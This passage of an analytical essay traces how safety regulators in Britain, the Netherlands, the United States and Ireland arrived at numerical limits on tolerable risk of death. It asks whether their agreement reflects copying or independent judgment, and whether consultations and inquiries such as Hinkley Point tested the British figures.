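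There was little public debate about the American number. Kelly reports that the FDA specifically asked for comments on 1 in a million as a threshold for "essentially zero" risk and received two. The agency also stated that the threshold did not define an acceptable level of residues.

Other agencies used the FDA's figure as one anyway. Rodricks believes that the 1977 regulation caught the attention of the EPA, which had to deal with carcinogens in air, water and soil and had no method for it. A former FDA lawyer told Kelly that people had repeated the figure so often that it gained the status of firm policy. In 1990 the EPA made it the starting point for decisions about cleaning up waste sites, within a range that ran up to 1 in 10,000. The American agencies that share the number thus got it, directly or indirectly, from the FDA, so counting them separately would be a mistake.

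### The same number over a lifetime and over a year

The FDA's number does seem to have arisen independently of Britain's. It started earlier, in a different field, and records trace it back to a cancer statistician. But it measures something different from the British number.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), as in force in August 2026, still sets the level at 1 in a million. It defines this as the maximum lifetime risk of cancer in the test animals. HSE's 1 in a million is the risk of death in a single year. Spread evenly over 70 years, the American figure becomes

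1 in 1,000,000 ÷ 70 = about 1.4 in 100 million a year,

which is 70 times stricter than the British level. Going the other way, someone who faced HSE's 1 in a million every year for 70 years would have a total risk of about 1 in 14,000.

In *One in a Million*, a column in a metal-finishing magazine, Dini lists everyday risks and puts the risk of dying in a 300-mile car journey at 1 in a million. By that measure, the American level equals the risk of making one such journey in a lifetime, and the British level equals the risk of making one every year.

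The true gap in deaths is somewhat wider than a factor of 70, because not everyone who gets cancer dies of it. The gap widens further because American cancer estimates are upper bounds, and the real risk may be much lower.

A compiler could easily mistake New Jersey's policy on waste incinerators for a copy of HSE's framework, but its numbers came from American cancer assessment and were lifetime risks, whereas HSE's are annual. As Kelly quotes the policy, the state's environmental department treated added risks below 1 in a million as negligible and those above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and judged anything in between case by case. HSE has the same two numbers for the public and the same three regions. But a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year, so New Jersey's unacceptable level was close to the level at which HSE's inspectors stop pressing for improvements.

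The same thing happens with 1 in 1,000. The National Academies reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, had not pushed the risk from workplace carcinogens below 1 in 1,000, largely because stricter limits were not technically feasible. That is the risk over a working life, which the agency takes to be 45 years, so it comes to about 1 in 45,000 a year. For one chemical, acrylonitrile, the remaining lifetime risk was 39 in 1,000, or about 1 in 1,150 a year. That is slightly below HSE's limit for British workers of 1 in 1,000 a year, although the lifetime figure is 39 times as high before conversion.

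### The nuclear goal of one-tenth of 1%

America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, took a different approach from the FDA. In 1986 it adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk for people nearby, and it defined "significant" by comparison with the risks they already faced. For an average person living close to a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. A parallel goal limited the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

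The average American then had about a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer. The goals therefore came to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year, on either side of HSE's 1 in a million. The goals and HSE's figure are all yearly risks of death, so they can be compared fairly with each other, but not with the FDA's figure.

The commission's goal is probably the best evidence of independent judgment outside Britain. The commission gave a reason for it, tied it to American data and published it in a form that did not start out as a power of ten. A regulator that simply wanted to adopt 1 in a million would not have needed such a roundabout method.

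Still, the method leaves a lot of room. The Dutch government and the American commission both took a small share of a background risk, but they chose different shares and different backgrounds:

| Background risk of death per year | 1% of it | 0.1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch children, all causes: 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Average American, accidents: 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |
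| Average person, all causes (HSE): 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The results span a factor of 1,000. The two governments' numbers are within a factor of two of each other because the Dutch combined a low baseline with a large share, while the Americans combined a higher baseline with a smaller share. Either government could have reached its number without working backwards from it, but people who already thought 1 in a million was about right would have found it easy to choose a baseline and a share that confirmed it.

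The 0.1% share was also in general use. The National Academies' *Commentary on Representative Safety Goals and Approaches* observes that American regulators rarely took much action against activities that contributed less than 0.1% of the average yearly risk of death or disability, but it gives no reason for this practice. The share applies to the total risk, not just the risk from accidents, so a background risk of 1 in 100 would give a threshold of about 1 in 100,000, some twenty times laxer than the nuclear goal.

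The commission used its goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, not as a limit above which a plant had to close. The goals can support the view that a risk of about 1 in a million a year is small, but they don't help answer HSE's other question of how large a risk has to be before nobody should have to bear it.

### Ancestors in common

Radiation specialists faced the problem of very small risks before the other groups discussed here. They came to assume that any dose, however small, carries some chance of cancer. If so, no dose is completely safe, and a regulator has to decide how much risk to allow. Rodricks recalls that the FDA's chief toxicologist, Leo Friedman, knew in 1974 that experts on radiation and chemical carcinogens thought this way, although most toxicologists did not. Dutch advisers on carcinogens also took the assumption from radiation research.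 The three countries therefore got the question of how much risk to allow from the same source, even where they answered it separately.

The British and Dutch figures of 1 in a million a year probably share an origin in radiation protection. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection suggested that members of the public would probably accept a risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year. Radiation specialists had probably influenced both HSE and Britain's chemical consultants, and the Dutch took their figure for carcinogens from radiation policy.

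The origin of the FDA's figure is harder to trace. The agency chose it in the same year that the radiological commission published its advice, so neither is likely to have copied the other, though both could have taken it from earlier discussion. Hutt's figure also applied to a whole lifetime, which suggests that it did not come from advice about yearly risks.

The radiological commission compared workers' risk from radiation with the death rate in safe industries, about 1 in 10,000 a year. The American nuclear regulator used this comparison when proposing its own limits for workers, and the Dutch employers relied on it in 1992. HSE knew the same literature but used high-risk trades as its comparison, which gave 1 in 1,000. So regulators could draw on the same source and still reach different numbers. American radiation advisers also departed from the familiar figure later. *Military / radiation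 "acceptable risk" numbers*, a set of notes on such advice, quotes a recommendation that treats 1 in 100,000 a year as acceptable and 1 in 10 million as negligible.

Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper is another possible source. Starr compared the death rates of many activities with their benefits to infer from people's behaviour what risks they would accept. The paper drew attention to the thousandfold difference between voluntary and involuntary risks, and to natural hazards as a yardstick for risks that people do not choose. That yardstick appears in all three countries. Buschmann noted in 1972 that 1 in 10 million was a tenth of the risk from natural disasters in the United States. In Britain, Trevor Kletz of ICI argued that an industrial risk should not exceed the risk from floods, earthquakes and lightning, which he put at about 1 in a million or less.

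Starr's reasoning did not lead everyone to the same figure. Van Trier used it to arrive at 1 in a billion. Authors took up the idea that the level of natural hazards marks a reasonable limit, but each was free to decide what that level was. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that 1 in a million had largely symbolic value, which would explain why authors reached it by so many different arguments.

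Starr's influence also makes it hard to treat the American agencies as independent of one another. He worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity companies funded. *De Minimis Risk* (Whipple, 1987) recounts that in 1985 the institute, the EPA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Society for Risk Analysis sponsored a workshop in Washington on risks too small to regulate. The commission adopted its safety goals the following year. It had already been working on them for some time, so the workshop can't have been their source, but the commission's staff were not choosing a number in isolation.

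Reginald Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, contributed a method. In 1967 he argued that engineers should design reactors against the whole range of accidents, from small and frequent to large and rare, instead of one worst believable accident. He drew a line on a graph of frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released, and required every possible accident to fall below it. F-N lines have the same form, with deaths in place of iodine. The American reactor safety study of 1975 also plotted frequency against consequences, and Dutch risk analysts learned a great deal from it. They also used British failure rates collected by the authority's reliability service.

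Farmer's graph of iodine releases did not directly give regulators a yearly limit for one person's risk of death. His work is therefore a likely common source of the societal-risk lines, on which countries disagree by factors of 100, but a doubtful source of the individual limits, on which some of them agree. This suggests that a shared method is not enough to produce shared numbers.

The Royal Society's study group, whose 1983 report influenced HSE, could have read nearly all of this work, since Farmer, Starr, the reactor study and the radiological advice had all appeared by 1977. Britain's low figure was therefore no more independent than the Dutch one, and the two cannot count as separate evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals come closest to being additional evidence, though its staff knew the same literature.

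These lineages offer no such support for the upper limits. The Dutch limit for residents is far stricter than Britain's, and American agencies mostly set no comparable limit. Later Dutch agreement with HSE's figure for workers would also be weak evidence, because the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment commissioned the study by Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003) when it was planning its own risk criteria for workers.

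## Does the pattern of agreement point to copying?

Regulators rarely say they copied a number. Ireland's energy regulator came close, but the only evidence most regulators leave is a limit, a date and perhaps a list of references. Anthropologists, editors of old texts and political scientists have had to distinguish copying from independent invention with similarly little evidence, and their methods work fairly well for risk limits.

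### How other fields detect copying

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among about 350 peoples. He had found that certain customs occurred together more often than expected by chance, and argued that one tended to cause the other. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the peoples were independent cases. If twenty neighbouring tribes had inherited both customs from one ancestor, or learned them from each other, Tylor had counted a single case twenty times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. One common remedy is to group societies by shared history and take only one from each group. For risk limits, that means counting countries whose limits share an origin as one case.

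The remedy works only if somebody knows which cases are related. Editors of ancient and medieval texts find this out from shared mistakes. If two handwritten copies both have the right word, that proves little, because each scribe may have preserved what the author wrote. If both leave out the same line or contain the same nonsense, one scribe probably copied the other, or both used the same faulty copy. The mistake has to be unusual, though, because scribes often skipped from one line to another that ended in the same word, and two could easily have done so separately.

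A shared peculiar feature that no argument requires is much better evidence of copying than a shared well-chosen risk limit, which two regulators might both reach by reasoning well.

Political scientists study the same problem in government policy. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) lists several ways in which countries end up with similar policies. In "independent problem-solving", governments respond alike to the same problem without knowing about each other's choices. In "emulation", a government wants to conform and copies a policy partly because many countries already use it. In "lesson-drawing", which lies between the two, a government studies a foreign policy and asks whether it would work at home. Experts from several countries may also develop a solution together that each government then adopts.

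Hardly any safety regulator since 1988 can meet the strict definition of independent problem-solving, because HSE's document was so well known. It is more useful to ask whether a regulator that knew the British numbers had its own reasons for choosing them. Holzinger and Knill also repeat the political scientist Colin Bennett's warning that similar policies alone do not show that one country influenced another.

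However, borrowing is a common cause of similarity, at least in environmental policy. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, studied the policies of 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. They found that these had become more alike mainly because of international agreements, but also to a considerable degree because governments communicated with each other.

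These fields suggest four tests for risk limits: whether the dates allow copying, whether the later body cites the earlier one, whether the two share wording or oddities, and whether they agree only where there was a model to copy.

### Dates, citations and oddities in the individual limits

None of the foreign regulators discussed so far had both of the common band's upper limits before HSE published them in 1988, so they could have copied the limits from Britain. The American FDA chose 1 in a million in 1977, too early to have copied that figure from Britain.

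In 1983 the Royal Society's study group gave 1 in 1,000 a year as an example of an unacceptable risk and 1 in a million as an example of a trivial one. HSE said it agreed, some years before it published its own limits. Its argument about miners and roofers may therefore have been partly a defence of a number it already favoured, like the Dutch argument about children's death rates.

Citations are more direct evidence of copying. Ireland's energy regulator, CER, cited HSE for both upper limits. A British study of the transport of dangerous goods, published in 1991, shares its origins with HSE's 1988 nuclear document. Williamson (1992), in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives*, reports that the study used the same numbers, treating 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public as intolerable, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The study came from a committee that advised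 the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE. Williamson was HSE's chief inspector of explosives, and the paper's references include the 1988 document.

Williamson presented the paper at an American military seminar on explosives safety. Anyone in the audience who later used the numbers could have cited a transport study as their source, and later readers would have had no obvious sign that the numbers came from nuclear regulation.

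A missing citation is much weaker evidence of independence, since HSE said its upper limits reflected international agreements but did not name them.

The numbers in the band are too round to count as oddities, but their arrangement is peculiar. HSE set separate limits for workers and the public only at the upper level, and the transport study and the Irish guidance do the same. CER justified separate limits by saying that workers benefit from the activity and know about its hazards, while the public generally does not. That reason applies just as well at the lower level, where CER made no distinction. A regulator working from its own reason would probably have noticed this, so the arrangement looks borrowed.

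CER's appendix also shares a mistake with HSE's 2001 document. Both treat HSE's planning figure of 1 in a million as a risk of death, but it is the risk of receiving a dangerous dose. Williamson, citing HSE's planning document, equates that with a risk of death of about 3 in 10 million. The shared mistake is only weak evidence of copying, because Cornwell and Meyer had made it in 1997, four years before HSE, which suggests that people can make it independently.

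### How 1 in 5,000 a year changed its meaning

The clearest trace of copying is in the limits on societal risk, and it leads back to Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to oil and gas installations. In 1973 United Refineries received planning permission to build an oil refinery there. A public inquiry later considered whether the government should revoke the permission, and in 1976 two ministers asked for a study of the dangers from all the island's installations, existing and proposed. The result was Britain's best-known study of chemical hazards. Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, shows that nuclear specialists at the UK Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate did the technical work for HSE.

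HSE published the report in June 1978, and the House of Commons debated Canvey that August. A member of Parliament welcomed one oil company's decision to postpone its refinery indefinitely, but complained that United Refineries still wanted to build (Hansard, 1978).

The study led to safety improvements. According to HSE, these reduced the chance of an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. Ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

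At this stage 1 in 5,000 was an estimate of the risk at one place after certain improvements. Ministers who accepted it had not said that they would have refused 1 in 4,000, or that they would accept 1 in 5,000 elsewhere. But it became a limit, and the harm attached to it kept changing:

| Source | Yearly frequency | Harm | Same line at 10 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvey Island after improvements | 1 in 5,000 | More than 1,500 casualties | Not a limit |
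| Transport study, 1991 | 1 in 5,000 | 500 deaths | 1 in 100 |
| HSE, 2001 | 1 in 5,000 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 1,000 |
| Irish land-use advice, 2010 | 1 in 5,000 | 50 deaths | 1 in 1,000 |
| CER, 2013 | 1 in 50,000 | 50 or more deaths, public only | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column assumes, as the British lines do, that ten times the deaths calls for one tenth of the frequency.

The transport committee took its standard for existing risks to people near ports, roads and railways from Canvey, which Williamson says had similar hazards and had gone through "the most searching technical and socio-political assessment". HSE called this borrowing "reading across". The committee drew a line through what Williamson calls the "Canvey point", at 500 deaths and 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's account of Canvey gives 1,500 casualties. Casualties can include the injured, so both figures might describe the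 same accident, but neither HSE nor Williamson explains the difference.

The change from 500 deaths to 50 matters more. In 2001 HSE wrote that its societal criteria came from Canvey and that the transport committee had endorsed the limit. But the committee's line would have allowed an accident that killed 50 or more people once in 500 years, while HSE's new criterion allowed one only once in 5,000 years. A reader who recognised the frequency would think HSE had repeated an established limit, when it had made the limit ten times stricter.

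HSE did not explain the change where it set out the criterion. The change may have been deliberate, because HSE had written in 1992 that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it has some choice about accepting a hazard, and the 2001 criterion was particularly for such cases. If so, HSE had a reason for the new limit, but neither the ministers who accepted Canvey nor the transport committee had approved anything so strict.

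Stanley and colleagues point out that HSE also changed its term for a risk above the limit, from "intolerable" in 2001 to "uncomfortably high" in its later guidance for inspectors of chemical sites. They think this was probably because HSE had no policy of forcing companies to reduce such risks. They say that, in practice, industry treats the two terms as equivalent.

Ireland's land-use advice probably belongs to this lineage too. The Health and Safety Authority shares HSE's figure for 50 deaths, and CER reports that the Authority regards once in 100,000 years for ten deaths as the upper end of what is broadly acceptable. These figures are for different numbers of deaths, but on the British slope the upper limit for ten deaths would be once in 1,000 years, exactly 100 times the broadly acceptable figure. HSE's guidance for inspectors also uses a factor of 100 between its upper and lower boundaries,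 whereas the transport study used a factor of 1,000.

The Irish advice thus matches the later British scheme in the frequency, the number of deaths and the gap between the lines. Stanley and colleagues date HSE's guidance to 2012, two years after the Irish advice, so the Irish authority cannot have copied that edition. The two could still share a source, either an earlier edition or a 1998 report by Ball and Floyd on which HSE's guidance drew.

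CER's stricter line for oil and gas shows signs of the same origin. CER defined the line by its value at 50 deaths, although a line that permits 1 in 1,000 a year for a single death has rounder values at 10 and 100. The only obvious reason to use 50 is to allow comparison with HSE. The slope and the factor of 100 between the lines are also British. CER therefore seems to have taken the shape from Britain and chosen the level itself.

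Even the level of CER's limit may have come from elsewhere. CER wrote that its limits were similar to those in some other countries, which it did not name, and at ten deaths its limit is the same as Hong Kong's. CER tested its line on real installations, so it did not simply copy. Still, a regulator whose number differs from the British one has not necessarily worked it out independently.

All five rows of the table are therefore connected in some way to one decision about one island. Counting the documents would greatly exaggerate how many societies had decided what risk of a large accident to tolerate.

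Canvey might also have influenced the individual limit for the public. *Risques inhérents aux différentes sources d'énergie*, an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin, gives the individual risk of death from the existing plants as 530 in a million a year before the improvements and 130 in a million afterwards. The second figure is about 1 in 7,700, which rounds to the 1 in 10,000 that HSE later chose. HSE did not mention Canvey when it explained that limit, and a second study in 1981 may have given ministers different figures, so the match is only suggestive.

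A matching figure would be weak evidence of copying without these other connections. Barnes also proposed 1 in 5,000 a year in his report on Hinkley Point, but as a limit on the average risk to workers at a plant, which is unrelated to accidents that kill 50 people. The same figure is the death rate for steelworkers in ICI's table of occupations. The British documents clearly share an origin, because HSE and the transport committee both named Canvey as their source.

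### How often regulators would match by chance

Round numbers make coincidences common. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 are plausible limits, and that each regulator picks one at random. A second regulator will match the first one time in three. For four regulators all to match, the other three must each pick the first one's number:

1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

So four regulators would agree by luck about one time in 27. That is unlikely enough to suggest a cause other than luck, but the calculation can't show whether the cause was copying or a good argument that all four had found.

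Chance is also a more plausible explanation for the agreement if regulators tend to favour one of the numbers. If 60% of them would choose the middle figure, 30% the laxest and 10% the strictest, two regulators will match 46% of the time, and four will all match about 14% of the time.

The figure of 1 in 27 also assumes that somebody picked the four regulators before looking at their limits. People who compile lists of agreeing countries usually look at the limits first. If ten regulators each choose one of three numbers, at least four must choose the same one, even if they all work independently. A list of only those four will appear to show a consensus.

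Agreement on both upper limits does not count as two coincidences, because HSE derived one limit from the other using a factor of ten, and a regulator elsewhere might well use the same factor.

A match on both 1 in 5,000 and 50 deaths is harder to explain by chance. If regulators use numbers that begin with 1, 2 or 5, they can choose from nine frequencies across three powers of ten and seven numbers of deaths from 10 to 1,000. Two regulators choosing at random would match on both one time in 63. The real chance is probably higher because some of these numbers are more popular than others, but the match is still better evidence of copying than a shared 1 in 10,000.

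Coincidences of this kind do occur. HSE proposed that the shelter on an oil platform should be breached less than once in 1,000 years. If a breach would kill everyone on a platform with 100 people on board, that limit falls exactly on the transport committee's line. With 60 people on board, it would have missed the line. The criterion had a different purpose, and HSE warned readers not to infer too close a parallel.

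### Why limits on large accidents differ so much

The remaining test is whether countries agree only where they had a model to copy. HSE published clear individual limits in 1988 and never changed them. Its position on societal risk was much less settled. In 1988 it suggested that a programme of modern reactors should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it had decided that it was difficult or impossible to say how many reactors would be tolerable, and turned to limiting the risk at each plant. The 2001 document gave a single point for societal risk and noted that some of the societal criteria were under review. Years later, *Societal Risk*, an HSE briefing for a group of outside specialists, still listed technical questions to resolve before anyone could build a system that explicitly took societal risk into account.

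A country that wanted to copy Britain could find a complete set of limits on individual risk but no equally settled limit for large accidents. Bodies that followed HSE have the same individual limits, while countries' limits on large accidents differ by a factor of 100 or more. This is roughly what we would expect if copying caused the agreement.

But independent regulators might produce the same pattern, because societal risk is a harder subject. One person's yearly chance of death means much the same in Dublin as in Rotterdam. A limit on large accidents depends on how closely people live to industry, whether it counts workers, how many plants it covers, and whether a hundred deaths at once are worse than a hundred separate ones. *Recommendations on land use*, a report by the board that investigated the 2005 explosion at Britain's Buncefield oil depot, calls land-use planning and societal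 risk the hardest subject the board had tackled, partly because it meant balancing strategic, economic, social, safety and environmental interests. Countries weigh those interests differently, so careful regulators could agree on limits for individual risk and still disagree on limits for large accidents.

On that view, regulators with no connection to HSE should also have arrived at its upper limits for individuals, but the Dutch and American regulators did not. Even Hong Kong's stricter limit for the public may have come partly from Britain, because HSE had published the same figure for planning a year earlier.

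The comparison is imperfect because the limits differ in whose risk they measure and which plants they cover. These differences also mean that the regulators were not all answering the same question about individual risk. The two upper limits appear together mainly in documents from HSE and from bodies that advised or cited it. The main exception is the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose work was familiar to the radiation specialists who advised HSE. Copying therefore explains the pattern in the upper limits better than independent judgment does.

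The figure of 1 in a million is more widespread and harder to trace to one country. It best fits what Holzinger and Knill call transnational problem-solving, in which experts who share training and assumptions develop an answer together. The radiation specialists of the 1970s may have reasoned well, but they reasoned as one group, so their agreement is not independent evidence from each country represented.

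The limits on large accidents roughly show how much regulators differ when they have no settled number to borrow. Those limits vary a hundredfold, partly because they differ in who and what they cover, and some of these regulators also borrowed from one another. Even so, if each country had set its limits on individual risk without a British model, those limits would probably differ by more than they do.

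## Did public inquiries and consultations put the borrowed numbers to a real test?

A regulator that copies a number can still test it afterwards by publishing it, explaining the reasoning, inviting objections and changing the number if the objections are good. A limit that survived this would have some support of its own, whoever thought of it first. Baybutt made this kind of argument when he told multinational companies to borrow HSE's approach, partly because HSE had consulted the public at length.

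A consultation's value as evidence for a risk limit depends on whether it could have changed the limit. For that, the people who bear the risk need to know the limit exists, and the regulator has to be willing to adopt a different one. Between 1988 and 2001 Britain held two consultations and one long inquiry that dealt with HSE's limits, and only the inquiry came close to meeting both conditions.

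### Comments on the 1988 document

Asking the public at all was new. The Health and Safety Commission brought together employers, trade unions and local authorities. *Il/legitimate risks* (Almond and Esbester, 2016) describes a general assumption that these groups spoke for everyone else. The Commission's chair, Bill Simpson, told a parliamentary committee in 1982 that it was sometimes hard to grasp what "public concern" meant. Ten years later, HSE noted that some people still thought public discussion of risk merely provoked objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

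The Commission invited comments on the 1988 document and published all of them. HSE gives the publication date as November 1988, but a minister gave it as 9 January in a written answer in Hansard (1989). He or she described the respondents only as "a number of individuals and organisations". A member of Parliament had asked whether the Energy Secretary would start a study of the document, and the minister did not offer one.

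Publishing every comment was good practice because it let outsiders check whether HSE had ignored an objection. But the comments had little visible effect on the three limits for individual risk, which stayed the same in the 1992 edition. HSE credited its one new figure for individuals to the Hinkley Point inquiry. It did drop its 1988 limit on serious accidents from a whole programme of reactors, so it could give up a number it had published.

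### Barnes's stricter figures

Michael Barnes, a senior barrister, examined the document at his inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. HSE gave evidence there on what risks were tolerable, but the energy department declined to, according to Hansard's *Hinkley Point*. The department's refusal left a gap because HSE held that Parliament and the public, not regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

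Barnes largely accepted the document as a clear and accurate account of the risks and of HSE's standards, but wanted stricter numbers. He proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum risk anyone should bear from a large plant in any industry, and made Barnes's figure a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

HSE justified this by interpreting what Barnes had meant. It first described the proposal as a limit for "such plant", just after a sentence about large hazardous plants of every kind. It then decided that Barnes was "in effect" stating what would make Hinkley Point acceptable. This reading is plausible because Barnes's job was to judge one application. The reading also spared HSE from explaining why someone living beside a chemical works should have to bear ten times the risk of someone living beside a new reactor. HSE said it accepted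 the stricter figure because new stations could broadly achieve it, which is an engineering reason rather than evidence of what the neighbours would tolerate.

The concession made little practical difference to the industry. HSE estimated that most people near a station built to its principles would face a total risk of about 1 in a million a year, and that only a handful would face a risk slightly above 1 in 100,000. It also expected no proposals for new designs in the near future, so at first there was nothing to apply the benchmark to.

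Barnes proposed that the average risk to workers at a plant should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE objected that an average depends on whom the operator counts. Suppose 100 radiation workers each face a risk of 1 in 2,500. If the operator also counts 100 office staff who face almost no risk, the average falls to 1 in 5,000 and the plant passes, although nobody is any safer. HSE therefore treated the figure as a check for managers and not as a standard of tolerability.

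HSE was right about averages, but it could have specified which workers to count, or lowered its own limit for the individual worker. Barnes's figure might have made a difference, because the worst nuclear installations would have failed to meet it. HSE estimated that the average risk to radiation workers ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 4,000 across installations. Power stations, at 1 in 10,000 or better, would have passed easily.

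HSE's leaders may also have been less interested in worker safety at the time. Almond and Esbester quote Roger Bibbings, then a trade union adviser, who recalled a meeting in the late 1980s at which HSE's director general called worker safety "a dead volcano" and public safety the live one.

The Hinkley Point inquiry is the nearest thing in the British record to an outside test of the limits. Someone independent of HSE heard the evidence and proposed 1 in 100,000 for a new power station, ten times stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE, which had set the original limit, then kept it. Anyone who cites British scrutiny as a reason to apply 1 in 10,000 to a new kind of hazard is therefore relying partly on an inquiry that produced a stricter recommendation.

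### The consultation before the 2001 document

HSE's May 1999 discussion document drew more than 150 responses, many of which combined the views of several parties. HSE reported that most comments were generally favourable and that nobody had identified an area where its tolerability criteria "would create difficulties".

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because limits this loose cause difficulties for hardly any employer. If the limits were too lax, the people with reason to complain were the most exposed workers and the neighbours of hazardous sites. HSE did not say in its preface how many of them replied. It did mention employers and others involved in health and safety, many of whom wanted to follow HSE's approach themselves.

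The document set out how HSE already made its decisions, so readers were commenting on an existing policy, not choosing among possible limits. Someone who preferred Barnes's figures would probably have had to bring them up unprompted. The changes HSE described afterwards were mostly clarifications, and it mentioned no change to a limit. HSE explained that the document was not guidance for employers, said more about good practice, and tried to correct the impression that it was moving away from risk assessment.

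In the late 1980s, the Department of Transport consulted on the value it should place on preventing one death when deciding which road schemes were worth the money. After reviewing the research, it proposed £500,000, which HSE described as the very bottom of the range that the studies suggested. The department had chosen this figure to avoid too big a jump from the value it was already using. Respondents widely endorsed the proposal, but many would presumably have endorsed a somewhat higher value too, so their approval did little to show that £500,000 was the right figure. HSE itself treated the department's value as a minimum.

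### Asking people directly

Some of the studies behind the road figure asked people directly what they would pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying. Others inferred this from what people already spent on safety, or from the extra pay they accepted for dangerous work. Such studies can help a regulator decide how much an operator should spend on reducing a risk, but they can't show the level above which a risk is intolerable whatever the benefits, because their answers are all amounts of money. Their results also varied a good deal.

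HSE later commissioned opinion research from firms such as MORI. According to Almond and Esbester, many of these studies examined attitudes to high-risk industries, especially among people living near them, and all of them found that the public wanted regulation. In Almond and Esbester's own focus groups, participants complained that health and safety rules were overcautious but agreed almost unanimously that the laws were needed. This is good evidence that people in Britain want a safety regulator, but it gives no particular support to a limit of 1 in 10,000, since people could want regulation just as much if the limit were 1 in 100,000.

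A survey about the limits themselves would be hard to design. HSE compared a chance of 1 in a million to picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar. On that scale, HSE's limit for the public is like picking the grain from a hundredth of a pound, and Barnes's is like picking it from a tenth of a pound. Few people have strong feelings about the difference, and many would probably answer according to how they felt about the factory.

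Western Australia's criteria may have better support, since Ireland's energy regulator, CER, mentioned that the state had consulted the public about them. The value of that consultation depends on whether residents could have changed the figure. Even if they could, CER cited Western Australia only for the 1 in a million figure, so the consultation cannot support the two upper limits.

### Why so few people objected

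In 1992 HSE wrote that there was "little sign of serious challenge" to its work, except sometimes from industry over costs. The remark comes from an appendix on planning advice, the transport of dangerous goods and offshore platforms, so it covers HSE's stricter planning figures and its early limits on large accidents. It cannot count as an endorsement of the figures of 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public.

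Developers had a motive to challenge HSE's planning advice, because they could lose money if HSE advised against a scheme. HSE had assessed more than 5,000 cases in 15 years. But many of those came before it published its planning criteria in 1989, and developers only had reason to complain that the criteria were too strict. Families who later bought houses near a chlorine store had reason to complain that the criteria were too lax, but they had probably never heard of the criteria.

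Even companies that disagree with a regulator often keep quiet. A nuclear operator told the taskforce behind the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that it had decided against modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like the idea. The regulator told the taskforce that nobody had asked. The taskforce found that operators were generally reluctant to challenge regulators because they feared delay, extra cost and damage to their reputation.

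Most members of the public had even less reason to speak up. *The Times* called industrial safety "a dry subject" in 1971, and Almond and Esbester describe later public attitudes as largely ambivalent or unconcerned. Some people may have known the numbers and been content with them, but people who didn't know them would also have stayed silent.

### Whether long use tests a limit

HSE's limits have been in use for more than 35 years, but years of use test a limit only if something comes close to it. If only bicycles ever cross a bridge, its ten-tonne weight limit could be badly wrong and nobody would find out.

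Brightmine's *R2P2*, a trade summary of the 2001 document, describes activities in HSE's unacceptable region as rare. It also reports that, in HSE's experience, following good practice is enough to control the risk in most cases. Good practice therefore accounts for much of Britain's safety record, which might have been much the same if the upper limit had been twice as high or half as high.

A plant's operating record cannot even show that it meets the limit for members of the public. Suppose the only danger to a plant's neighbours is one large accident that would kill them all, with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. The plant would still have about a 96% chance of running for 40 years without the accident. If it did, its neighbours would have faced a risk that was intolerable by HSE's standard, but the plant's perfect record would look like evidence that the standard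 worked.

The workers' limit is easier to check against experience. A company with 1,000 employees who each faced an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 would have about one death a year. Inspectors, unions and newspapers in Britain today would be unlikely to leave such a company alone for long, which suggests that people there now tolerate less risk than the limit allows.

The lower figure, 1 in a million, has been tested more, because British nuclear sites work to targets derived from it. When the nuclear regulator updated its principles in 2006, it tightened its radiation targets to reflect the lower average doses that operators had already achieved, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* objected that the targets were now below internationally recommended levels, which raised costs without meaningfully improving safety. The radiological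 commission recommends planning for a member of the public to receive no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year from a single source, 15 times the British benchmark of 0.02.

That challenge came from people who thought the rules too strict. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) wrote in its interim report that many stakeholders wanted a fresh look at how the industry applied the duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. The taskforce had asked what changes would encourage "a more proportionate approach", which implied that the existing approach was not proportionate enough. Stop Sizewell C, a group that campaigns against a new power station in Suffolk, replied in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that nuclear regulation was already generally proportionate.

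In March 2026 the UK government announced the terms for its expert panel on tolerable nuclear risk. The panel could ask whether the nuclear industry should derive its targets from HSE's framework, and could compare British practice with that of other countries. It could not consider changing HSE's numerical boundaries, because regulators in other industries also use them to help make consistent decisions.

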